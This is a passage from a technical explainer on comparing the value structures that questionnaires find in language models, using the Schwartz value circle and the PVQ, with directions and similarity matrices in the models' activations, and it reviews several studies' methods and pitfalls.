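# Checking the value structure found by benchmarks against language models' internal representations

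## Value questionnaires and directions in activation space

A value questionnaire measures how much a respondent cares about different goals in life, such as success, security or the welfare of others. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, and researchers now also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each set of answers gives a score for each value. Researchers can compare the scores across many sets of answers to find the value structure, meaning which values rise together and which oppose each other. For example, people who give high priority to benevolence (the welfare of those close to them) also tend to give high priority to universalism (the welfare of everyone) and lower priority to achievement.

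Language models can produce the same pattern, at least under some prompts. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a 57-item questionnaire, hundreds of times each. The correlations among a model's answers came close to the human ones when they prompted it to answer as a person who holds one particular value, but not when the prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions.

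Researchers can check the value structure in a model's answers against its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before answering. If the answers place benevolence beside universalism and opposite achievement, a researcher can look for a direction in the activations that goes with each of the three values, then check whether the directions for benevolence and universalism lie close together while the one for achievement points away. If so, two very different methods have produced the same structure. Otherwise, at least one of them may be measuring something other than what its users think.

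### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of this work relies on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance from person to person and guide people's choices. In *Basic Human Values*, he derives ten values from three requirements that every human group must meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of the group. The table follows his later summary, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), which also lists the narrower values in the theory's refined version.

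| Higher-order group | Basic value | Goal | Finer values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Unchanged |
| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Unchanged |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Unchanged |
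| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Unchanged |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people one deals with often | Caring; dependability |
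| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The refined theory adds two more values that sit on borders, bringing the total to nineteen. Face (protecting one's public image) sits between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility sits between conservation and self-transcendence.

The rows of the table run around a circle, so universalism at the bottom adjoins self-direction at the top. Schwartz bases this arrangement on what happens when people act on their values. Compatible values lie near each other, and conflict increases with distance around the circle. Seeking personal success often gets in the way of helping others who need it, so achievement lies opposite benevolence. Achievement is compatible with power because success tends to raise a person's standing and authority. Stimulation conflicts with tradition because seeking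 novelty undermines old customs. Two broad oppositions summarize the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

The circle also implies that if one value correlates most strongly with a choice, the correlations for the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz reports a money game with 90 participants in which cooperating meant giving up a little so that a groupmate would gain a lot. Benevolence correlated with cooperation at 0.38 and power at −0.37, and the other eight values fell in between in exactly the predicted order. Of the participants who rated benevolence high and power low, 87 percent cooperated, against 35 to 43 percent in the other groups. The sample is small, but in it the opposition between benevolence and power appears in people's choices as well as in their questionnaire answers.

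People can disagree completely about which values matter most and still share this structure. Schwartz reports evidence for it from samples in 67 nations. Likewise, a language model could rank power first and benevolence last, and its values could still be related to one another as they are in humans.

The number of values in the circle is partly a matter of convenience, since the theory treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they find useful. Schwartz and his co-authors divided it into nineteen values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), with data from 6,059 people in ten countries. Work on language processing often uses the twenty categories that Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues developed in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (2022) to label the values behind written arguments. Their extra category is "universalism: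 objectivity", which covers the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) places these twenty categories 18 degrees apart around a circle. In its ordering, benevolence: dependability is directly opposite achievement, ten steps away, and benevolence: caring is next to universalism: concern. Comparing the three values in the opening example therefore tests both a pair of predicted neighbors and a pair of predicted opposites.

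### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes people, and respondents rate how similar each one is to them instead of directly rating the importance of values such as benevolence. The scale runs from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One item describes a person who finds it important to look after those they are close to, and a high rating counts toward benevolence-caring. This indirect format relies on Schwartz's explicit assumption that people can recognize their own values when comparing themselves with someone else, even if they have never put those values into abstract terms.

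The revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. The score for a value is the average of its items. Researchers usually then center the score by subtracting the respondent's average over all 57 items. For example, a hypothetical respondent who answers 6, 5 and 6 on the benevolence-caring items and averages 4.2 over the whole questionnaire has a raw score of 5.67 and a centered score of 1.47 for that value. Centering removes the effect of a respondent's habit of rating everything high or low. It also fits the theory, in which choices depend on how important a value is relative to competing values.

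Even with human respondents, the questionnaire does not always separate the values. Schwartz compared its versions using dozens of samples for each, and the PVQ-RR distinguished all ten basic values in 80 percent of samples and all nineteen finer ones in 65 percent. The older 40-item version distinguished all ten in only 44 percent, though many of the samples were small, which makes the values harder to separate. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. A model whose answers don't reproduce every detail of the circle may therefore be doing no worse than some groups of people.

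Researchers give the PVQ to a language model by putting the items into the prompt and asking for ratings. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, average the ratings over three wordings of the prompt, because the wording can change a model's rating. They also let the models answer the 40-item version in free text, which another model scores from 0 to 10.

One completed questionnaire is enough to score a model on each value, but calculating correlations between values requires many questionnaires with different answers. Human respondents differ from one another, so their answers vary. A single model given the same instructions repeatedly may answer almost identically each time, so researchers vary the prompt, for instance by assigning the model a persona. The value structure they find therefore depends on both the model and the prompts.

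### Moral Foundations Theory

Some studies instead use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into foundations. In the familiar version, these are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care and fairness are called individualizing foundations because they protect individual people, and the other three are called binding foundations because they hold groups together. A 2023 revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution) and renames sanctity as purity. Abootorabi and colleagues use this revision and count equality as individualizing and proportionality as binding.

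The theory is a less demanding test of structure than Schwartz's, with no circle or opposing pairs. It predicts only that foundations within a group resemble each other more than foundations from different groups, and many arrangements would satisfy that.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer computes an update, using the token's own vector and those of the tokens before it, and adds the update to what is already there:

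*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + the layer's update*

The running sum is called the residual stream. Studies of values mostly use "activation" to mean the state of this sum for one token at one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model that Han and colleagues study, an activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. A 100-token response therefore produces 100 such lists at each layer, which researchers commonly average into one.

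The choice of layer matters because early layers still mostly represent individual words, and the last ones mostly represent the choice of the next token. Han and colleagues found that interventions on values worked best in the middle layers of the models they tested. Abootorabi and colleagues choose the layer where activations for text that does and doesn't express a value are easiest to tell apart, which was layer 15 in one nine-billion-parameter model.

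All of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes many concepts as approximately linear directions in activation space. A point further along such a direction would represent more of the concept. Researchers have found such directions for personality traits, emotions and other concepts. The idea remains a hypothesis, and the methods below would miss a value that a model encodes in a more complex way.

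### Finding a direction for a value

One method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. The researcher collects activations from texts that do and do not express benevolence, labels them, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*w · a + b*

is positive for the benevolent texts and negative for the others. Here *a* is the activation, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The weight vector *w* then serves as the value direction.

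The other method is the difference in means, which needs no training:

*v = mean(activations where the value is expressed) − mean(activations where it is not)*

Han and colleagues applied it to text that the model wrote. They had the model respond to 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations under two conditions, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritize a given value. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. Each condition gave a separate direction for each of the ten values.

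Abootorabi and colleagues use ready-made answers instead. For each of the twenty values, they sample 200 questions, each with one answer that fits the value and one that is neutral toward it. Most of the fitting answers come from arguments that people had annotated for values, and a language model wrote the neutral ones. They manually checked 100 generated examples and judged 89 percent valid. In the failures, the neutral answer often still expressed the value or did not contrast enough with the other answer, and errors like these carry over into the direction.

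Probes and differences in means can give different directions from the same data. In an invented model whose activations contain just two numbers, texts that express a value average (3, 1) and texts that do not average (1, 1). The difference in means is (2, 0), which ignores the second number. If both numbers vary equally within each group and have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier (assuming bell-shaped variation) points along (1, −0.8), almost 39 degrees away from the difference in means. The second number can't separate the groups by itself, but it is correlated with the noise in the first, so a good probe uses it to subtract some of that noise. The probe's direction is better for telling the texts apart, while the difference in means describes how they differ on average. Two studies may therefore disagree about the geometry of values because they used different methods.

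### Comparing, changing and decomposing directions

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two directions are:

*cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)*

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Schwartz's circle of values predicts a high cosine between the directions for benevolence and universalism, and a low or negative one between those for benevolence and achievement. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.017, so even modest cosines can be informative.

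Unlike random directions, real value directions may all share a component, for instance because each partly separates value-laden text from neutral text, and this raises every cosine. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore subtract the average of all twenty vectors before comparing them, much as users of the PVQ center their scores. A negative cosine then means that two values lie on opposite sides of the average value direction. The cosines for the 190 pairs of values form a similarity matrix that researchers can test against another.

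So far this is only reading. A probe can pick up information that is present in the activations but has no influence on what the model writes. Steering addresses that problem by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

*new activation = a + αv*

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If adding the benevolence direction raises the model's ratings on benevolence items, the direction has a causal effect on the answers. Too large an α harms the model's general performance, so Han and colleagues chose the largest value that lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than five points. There may be several ways to push a model toward the same answer, so a successful steering experiment does not by itself show that the direction captures the meaning of a value.

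Another difficulty is that single numbers in an activation often respond to several unrelated concepts. To address this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because only a few directions can be active at once, many of them come to represent one recognizable concept. Researchers can then build a value direction from the relevant dictionary directions rather than from the raw activation.

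### Why a second measurement is useful

A questionnaire score is an inference from outputs, for people as well as for language models. Schwartz infers people's values from the portraits they find similar to themselves, and decades of evidence, of which the money game is a small part, show that these scores correlate with behavior. The inference is less certain for language models. Rozen and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4, given only the plain instructions, ranked obedience to rules first among the nineteen values and care for close others eighteenth, while people rank them sixteenth and first. Averaged over prompts that each named one value to hold, the same model ranked benevolence at or near the top.

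Activations do not depend on a model's rating of itself, but they have their own sources of error, such as wrong labels, texts that differ in topic as well as in value, or a poorly chosen layer. Psychologists use the term convergent validity for agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods tend to go wrong in different ways. For example, a quirk of the answer scale is unlikely to appear in directions taken from ordinary conversations. Disagreement is a reason to doubt one of the methods, though it does not show which. Questionnaires and activations are not fully independent, because both draw on the same model and the same training text. If words for kindness and words for equality often occur together in that text, this alone could make benevolence and universalism appear close in both the answers and the activations.

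A model represents the concept of benevolence if its activations differ systematically between text that expresses benevolence and text that does not. It prioritizes benevolence if it favors the welfare of others over a conflicting goal, such as winning.

A study's conclusions also depend on its reference structure, meaning whatever it compares its measurements with. Abootorabi and colleagues compare activations with a theory, the Schwartz circle. Rozen and colleagues compare answers with human data. Either comparison can succeed even if a model's answers disagree with its activations. To test a questionnaire directly, a study has to compare answers and activations from the same model.

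## The value structure that models' answers suggest

Researchers can correlate values only when answers differ. To get different answers from language models, they have used personas, repeated runs, changed situations and multiple models.

### From ratings to a map of values

Rozen and colleagues follow the procedure that psychologists use for people. They calculate nineteen centered scores from each completed questionnaire, then take every pair of values and correlate their scores across questionnaires:

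*r = covariance of the two scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)*

Suppose a model answers under four different prompts. Its centered benevolence scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and its achievement scores are −1.0, −0.6, 0.2 and 1.4. The correlation is −0.98, an almost perfect opposition. If the benevolence score had been 1.5 all four times, its standard deviation would be zero. The correlation formula divides by that standard deviation, so the correlation would be undefined whatever the achievement scores were.

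This happened to Rozen and colleagues with Gemma 2 27B, one of their six models. They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, with only the plain questionnaire instructions, Gemma 2 27B gave some values the same score in every run, so the researchers could not calculate the correlations.

Centering tends to make the correlations slightly more negative, because each respondent's centered scores add up to zero and one value can only rise if others fall. Nineteen unrelated values with equal spread would correlate at about −0.06 instead of zero, so a negative correlation has to be clearly stronger than that to suggest that two values are opposed.

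Nineteen values give 171 correlations, one for each pair. Multidimensional scaling turns them into a map that places strongly correlated values close together and opposed values far apart. For human data, the map is roughly Schwartz's circle. Such a map has no natural orientation, so Rozen and colleagues use Procrustes analysis to rotate and shift each model's map to match, as closely as possible, a map made from Schwartz and Cieciuch's survey data. They then add up the squared distances between matching points, so a sum of zero would mean that the two maps coincide.

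### Choosing what varies

The same calculation can describe quite different things, depending on where the variation comes from.

| What varies | What a positive correlation between benevolence and universalism then means |
|---|---|
| People | People who care more about one also tend to care more about the other |
| The persona in the prompt | When the model plays someone who favors one, it tends to favor the other too |
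| The model | Models that express one more strongly tend to express the other more strongly |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | When chance moves the model's answers on one, its answers on the other tend to move the same way |
| The situation in the prompt | Circumstances that raise one tend to raise the other |

Two values can correlate differently across models than within one model. A large model might write fuller answers than a small one and so express both benevolence and achievement more strongly. The two values would then rise together across the two models, even if one falls as the other rises when the persona changes within each model. Both results would be correct, but only the result within each model resembles what Schwartz means by a conflict between values.

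### Personas and named values

Rozen and colleagues compared five prompts, running each one 300 times per model at each temperature. They put all 57 items in one conversation to see whether the answers looked as if a single person had given them. One prompt gave only the plain instructions. Three others asked the model to answer as someone with a given title and surname, as someone with a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a character the model had described earlier in two or three sentences. The fifth, which they call value anchoring, asked the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, for example a person who is "obeying all rules and laws". The anchor phrases come from a different questionnaire, so they do not repeat the items.

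The table gives the distance between each model's map and the human one, first at temperature 0 and then at 0.7. Lower numbers mean a closer fit.

| Model | Plain instructions | Named value | Demographic details | Generated persona | Title and surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (early version) | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
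| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.17 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

Naming a value in the prompt gives the closest fit to the human structure almost everywhere, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.95, and the fit barely changes with temperature. Many combinations of model and prompt also produce average scores that rank the values much as people do, with a rank correlation above 0.8, including some whose maps look nothing like a circle. A model can therefore match people on which values matter most but not on which values go together.

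Rozen and colleagues also looked at how the named value affects the other scores. In five of the six models, the average score falls off in a smooth wave with distance from the named value around Schwartz's circle. A little trigonometry shows why that is enough to produce the circle. Suppose value *i* sits at angle *θᵢ*, the named value sits at angle *θₐ*, and the score is

*score of i when a is named = usual level of i + A cos(θᵢ − θₐ)*

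where *A* is the size of the effect. If the named values are evenly spaced around the circle, averaging over them gives every value a variance of *A²/2* and every pair a covariance of *(A²/2) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)*. The usual levels drop out, and so does *A*:

*correlation of i and j = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)*

With nineteen values, neighboring values would correlate at 0.95 and the most distant pairs at −0.99. Random variation would weaken these correlations without changing their order. A model will therefore produce the circle if it adjusts its other answers to suit the one value it has been told to hold, whether or not it has priorities of its own.

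That adjustment is still a real finding, since the prompt names one value and the model supplies the other eighteen scores. But the evidence is weaker than 300 runs would normally provide. With about twenty named values, there are about fifteen runs per value, and at temperature zero those fifteen will be nearly identical. The correlations are therefore based on something closer to twenty respondents than to 300.

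The Gemma 2 models don't quite fit this explanation. Gemma 2 9B is the only model without the smooth wave, yet its map is among the closest to the human one. At the higher temperature, Gemma 2 27B comes slightly closer to the human structure when the prompt gives demographic details (0.15) than when it names a value (0.17), and Gemma 2 9B does almost as well with only a title and surname. Since these prompts don't name a value, a persona with fairly little detail seems to be enough to bring out a human-like structure in some models.

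### A structure derived from free text

Schwartz's nineteen values are built into the questionnaire that Rozen and colleagues used. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead tried to derive the categories from what models write. They collected value-laden text from several datasets of model outputs, had language models extract the values behind it, and removed near-duplicates, which reduced 1,183 distinct terms to 123 values, such as equity, boldness and punctuality.

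They then wrote one question asking for advice for each of the 123 values and put all of them to 693 "subjects", made by combining 33 models with 21 prompts. One language model broke the responses into short value-laden statements, and another judged how far these supported or opposed each value. Principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation, gave five factors:

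| Factor | Some of the values in it | Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure; stability counts against it | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.72 |

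Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the values within a factor agree, and psychologists commonly look for at least 0.7. Ye and colleagues reached that level after dropping some values that didn't fit cleanly. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. Ye and colleagues fitted a standard circular model to these correlations and concluded that the factors form a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following. But five factors have only ten correlations between them, so a circle is much easier to fit than with nineteen values.

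They also scored the same subjects on Schwartz's ten values. Risk-taking correlates at about 0.6 with self-direction and stimulation, −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity. This pattern is very close to Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. His other opposition, between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, is less clear. Social responsibility correlates at 0.65 with benevolence, but only −0.35 with power and almost exactly zero with achievement.

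The recovery of the first opposition is less independent of Schwartz's theory than it looks. Nineteen of the 21 prompts follow Rozen and colleagues in telling the model to desire one of Schwartz's nineteen values. Another names animal welfare, and the last asks for a helpful assistant. Much of the variation among the 693 subjects therefore follows Schwartz's categories from the start. Ye and colleagues had a good reason to use these prompts. They argue that changing sampling settings such as temperature, as Biedma and colleagues did to build an earlier value system, doesn't push models toward different values. But the prompts make it hard to tell which part of the structure comes from the models themselves.

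Differences between the models may also shape the factors. The models range from half a billion parameters to the GPT-4 family. The social responsibility factor contains more than forty values, including accuracy, comprehension and professionalism, which sound more like signs of a capable model than concern for others. The judging model could also add structure, for instance if it counts nearly every statement in favor of equity as also favoring equality.

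Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with Schwartz's values using confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a proposed grouping reproduces the observed correlations. On a fit index where 1 is perfect, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. Psychologists usually want at least 0.90, so none fits well. On RMSEA, another fit measure where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse (0.12) than the two versions of Schwartz's system (0.10 and 0.11). The comparison also favors the five factors, because Ye and colleagues derived them from the same kind of data, while a text-similarity model assigned the 123 values to Schwartz's categories. These results give little reason to prefer either structure as a description of language models.

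### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Another way to study a model's values is to avoid personas and ask the model the same thing several times. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, did this with a Q-sort, in which the respondent sorts statements into columns of fixed size. Their 140 moral statements cover all of Schwartz's values. Only eight can go in the top column and eight in the bottom one, so a respondent can't rate everything as important. In the study, 35 people from 22 countries sorted the statements. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, ten times at each of two temperatures, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns.

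The human sorts fell into three shared viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues call empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (eight) and liberty and accountability (five). A statement's positions in the three viewpoints are its coordinates in the human item geometry, which is a map of statements instead of values. For a model, principal component analysis of its ten sorts also gives each statement three coordinates. Two scores measure how closely the geometries agree. One is the correlation between the coordinates after rotating the human geometry to match the model's, and the other is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances between statements. Both scores would be 1 for perfect agreement.

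Agreement was low. The best score after rotation was 0.372, for GPT-5.1, and the best rank correlation was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3. Many scores were close to zero. In five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the model gave the same ranking in all ten runs. These were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B at both temperatures and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at temperature zero. Zheng and colleagues rightly treat the geometry in these cases as undefined, since identical rankings contain no information about which statements vary together.

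These cases show a problem with the other scores too. The human geometry comes from differences between people with different viewpoints, while a model's geometry comes from differences between repeated runs of one prompt. A model that sorted the statements exactly as the largest human group did in every run would have no geometry and no score. If a model's sorts vary only slightly, its geometry rests on a few small changes. This is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ten sorts at temperature zero correlate with one another at 0.997 and whose score after rotation is 0.065.

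At temperature zero, the three models whose repeated sorts agreed least (GPT-5.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3) had the three highest scores after rotation. The same three scored highest at temperature 0.7. The score therefore seems to depend partly on how much a model's sorts vary. Zheng and colleagues present the low scores as evidence that models and people organize values differently. The scores could also be low because chance variation within one model is a poor substitute for disagreement among people.

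### Different situations

Researchers can also keep the model and the questions fixed and change the circumstances. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 242 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes on subjects such as religion, politics and the economy. They placed each item in 625 contexts, which combined five levels each of economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. This produced about 150,000 questions for each of 106 models. The paper reports a total of about 31.8 million queries, roughly twice the number needed to ask each model every question once.

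Each model thus has many value profiles instead of one, and Zhang and colleagues compare these with the profiles of about 95,000 people. Most models are further from even the closest national group than any two national groups are from each other. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less across all the contexts than people within any country vary from one another. Zhang and colleagues call this value crystallization.

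Most of their evidence concerns average scores, though. The distance they use has one part for differences between averages and another for differences in spread and correlation, and the averages account for about 92 percent of the squared distance. The small remainder does not show that models and people share a value structure, because tightly clustered scores have little spread or correlation to add to the distance.

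The survey was also not written to measure Schwartz's ten values, so Zhang and colleagues decided whether each item counts for each value, against it or not at all. One item can affect the scores for several values. If agreement with a strict law counts toward security and against self-direction, for example, any change in the answer moves the two scores in opposite directions. The scores then correlate negatively even if the model doesn't connect the two values, so the correlations would partly reflect the scoring rule. The PVQ avoids this problem because each of its items belongs to only one value.

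### Rewording and option order

We can trust a structure calculated from answers only if the answers don't depend too much on irrelevant details. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, using 206 questions from the World Values Survey and models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One prompt format gave plain instructions, another started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and a third included an unrelated example question about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the option labels, or replaced the letters with digits.

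Each of these changes often altered the answer, though none affects what the question means. This was true for all three ways of measuring the answer: the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole option text, and the option chosen most often in ten written responses. Probabilities of the whole text were the most stable, and larger models were more stable than small ones. Averaging over the three prompt formats did not remove the effect of labels and option order. Models that were sensitive to one kind of change also tended to be sensitive to the other.

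Shen and colleagues measured changes in individual answers and in the probabilities of the options. Their results cast doubt on scores built from those answers, especially scores based on few items, but they did not measure whether the correlations between values change. Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1 and averaged three rankings per wording. The averages from different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Single rankings under one wording correlate at almost 0.5, so averages of three should correlate at about 0.7 if the wording made no difference. With only three runs per wording, Zheng and colleagues could not compute a geometry.

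The effect on structure depends on the kind of instability. If every run shifted a score by the same amount, the correlations would not change at all. Random shifts pull correlations toward zero:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)*

Two values that truly correlate at −0.6, each measured with a reliability of 0.5, would show a correlation of −0.3. If all values are measured about equally reliably, the order of the correlations and the circle can both survive this weakening. A preference for options in a certain position could be worse than low reliability, because it shifts many answers together. Centering removes most of this bias in the PVQ, where a high rating always counts toward the value, but it would not do so in a survey where the same option counts for one value and against another.

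Some evidence suggests that the structure can be fairly stable. Rozen and colleagues gave the items to the Llama models one at a time instead of all at once and found no significant difference in their analyses. When the prompt named a value, changing the temperature moved the fit by at most 0.02, but under the plain instructions the same change moved the fit of Gemma 2 9B from 0.42 to 0.82. The structure seems to be stable when the prompts create large, systematic differences in the answers, and unreliable when the answers differ mostly by chance. How it responds to the specific changes that Shen and colleagues made is still an open question.

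### Explanations for a human-like structure

A human-like structure could reflect stable priorities in the model, but the evidence for this is weak. A model that really favored some outcomes over others might face the same conflicts between goals as people do. However, when Shen and colleagues asked models to rate actions in everyday situations, the ratings mostly correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with the values the models had expressed. The lack of a circle under plain instructions is not evidence against stable priorities, because a model with perfectly stable priorities would answer the same way every time, leaving no variation to correlate.

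The structure could also come from playing a persona. Rozen and colleagues get their best results by assigning one, and the trigonometry above shows that consistent role-play is enough to produce the structure. In that case, the structure belongs to the personas a model can play and might be of little use for predicting what the model does without an assigned persona. It would still matter in the many products that assign one.

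Finally, the model may have learned how people answer. Its training text contains a lot about people and their values, probably including discussions of Schwartz's theory. Shen and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt moved almost every model's answers closer to that country's survey results, although written responses moved less in some models. A model could use similar knowledge to predict that a person devoted to helping others will give power a low rating. Even without such knowledge, similar wording in the items could produce some of the agreement.

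Role-play probably depends on knowledge of this kind, so these two explanations predict much the same answers. If the model has stable priorities, the same oppositions should also guide its choices when it has no persona to play and no questionnaire to fill in.

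## How two value structures are compared

Researchers can use activations to look for these oppositions without a questionnaire. They turn the directions for a set of values into a similarity matrix, then measure how well it matches the matrix for a reference structure. Several choices in this calculation can change the result.

### From directions to a similarity matrix

Abootorabi and colleagues compare the directions for twenty values with the Schwartz circle in five steps:

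1. Extract one direction for each value, all at the same layer.
2. Average the twenty directions and subtract the average from each of them.
3. Divide each result by its length, so that all twenty have length 1.
4. Take the dot product of every pair. For vectors of length 1, this is the cosine.
5. Correlate the 190 cosines with the 190 matching entries of the reference matrix.

The reference matrix comes from the circle. With neighbors 18 degrees apart, two values that are *k* steps apart by the shorter way round have a predicted similarity of

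*T = cos(k × 18°)*

The cosine between two values is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. These figures assume that the values are evenly spaced, but Schwartz's theory specifies their order more firmly than the angles between them. The calculation leaves out the diagonal of each matrix because every value has a cosine of 1 with itself, whatever the structure.

The directions in step 1 are only estimates. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes with 2,048 weights on 32 pairs of texts per concept, then checked the directions by redrawing the pairs at random 200 times and retraining the probes. The cosine between the new and original directions was typically 0.74 to 0.80 in the early layers and mostly above 0.8 in later layers. Random errors in two directions usually pull the cosine between them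 toward zero, so a matrix with no visible structure may just come from too little text.

### Subtracting the average direction

Suppose a small circle has four values, with these directions in order around it:

(3, 1, 0), (3, 0, 1), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, −1)

The raw cosines are 0.9 for neighbors and 0.8 for opposites, so all four values look much alike. The average direction is (3, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves

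(0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, −1)

The cosines are now 0 for neighbors and −1 for opposites, as expected for a four-value circle. The large first number represents the component that real value directions share.

Centering completely removes the shared component here because all four directions contain the same amount of it. If the second and fourth directions were (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) instead, centering would give −0.5 for neighbors and 0 for opposites, making opposites more similar than neighbors, the reverse of the prediction. Dividing by length before centering would largely fix this, giving −0.06 for neighbors and −0.75 and −0.94 for the two pairs of opposites. The order of steps 2 and 3 can therefore matter. Abootorabi and colleagues center first.

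Centering also creates negative cosines, just as it pushes the correlations between questionnaire scores slightly downward. Take *n* directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Subtracting their average lowers each dot product from 0 to −1/*n* and each squared length from 1 to (*n* − 1)/*n*, so every cosine becomes

*−1/(n − 1)*

Four unrelated directions end up with cosines of −0.33, and twenty with cosines of −0.05, so a negative cosine alone doesn't prove that two values are opposed. The average cosine can't distinguish a circle of values from unrelated directions either, because the cosines in a perfect twenty-value circle also average −0.05. The evidence comes from which pairs fall above and below that level.

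### Pearson and Spearman correlations

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the cosines follow a straight line when plotted against the predicted similarities. Spearman's correlation first replaces both sets of numbers with their ranks, so it depends only on whether the pairs predicted to be more similar have higher cosines. Spearman's is safer if the spacing of values around the circle is uncertain.

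Neither depends on the overall level of the cosines or on the size of the differences between them. In the four-value example, the raw cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate perfectly with the circle, although no pair looks opposed. A regression slope would measure the size of the differences, but ridge probes, a common type of linear probe, can inflate the slope.

A moderate correlation is hard to interpret without looking at the matrix. Suppose each of the twenty values resembles only its two neighbors, and all other pairs are equally unrelated. This matrix has no oppositions, but its Pearson correlation with the circle is 0.50. Four clusters of five neighboring values, again with no oppositions, would give 0.62. The best correlation that Abootorabi and colleagues report is 0.51, so the cosines of the opposing pairs need to be checked separately. They partly do this with a score that subtracts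 the average cosine for opposing groups from the average for closely related values, but the score can also be high just because related values are close.

### The Mantel test

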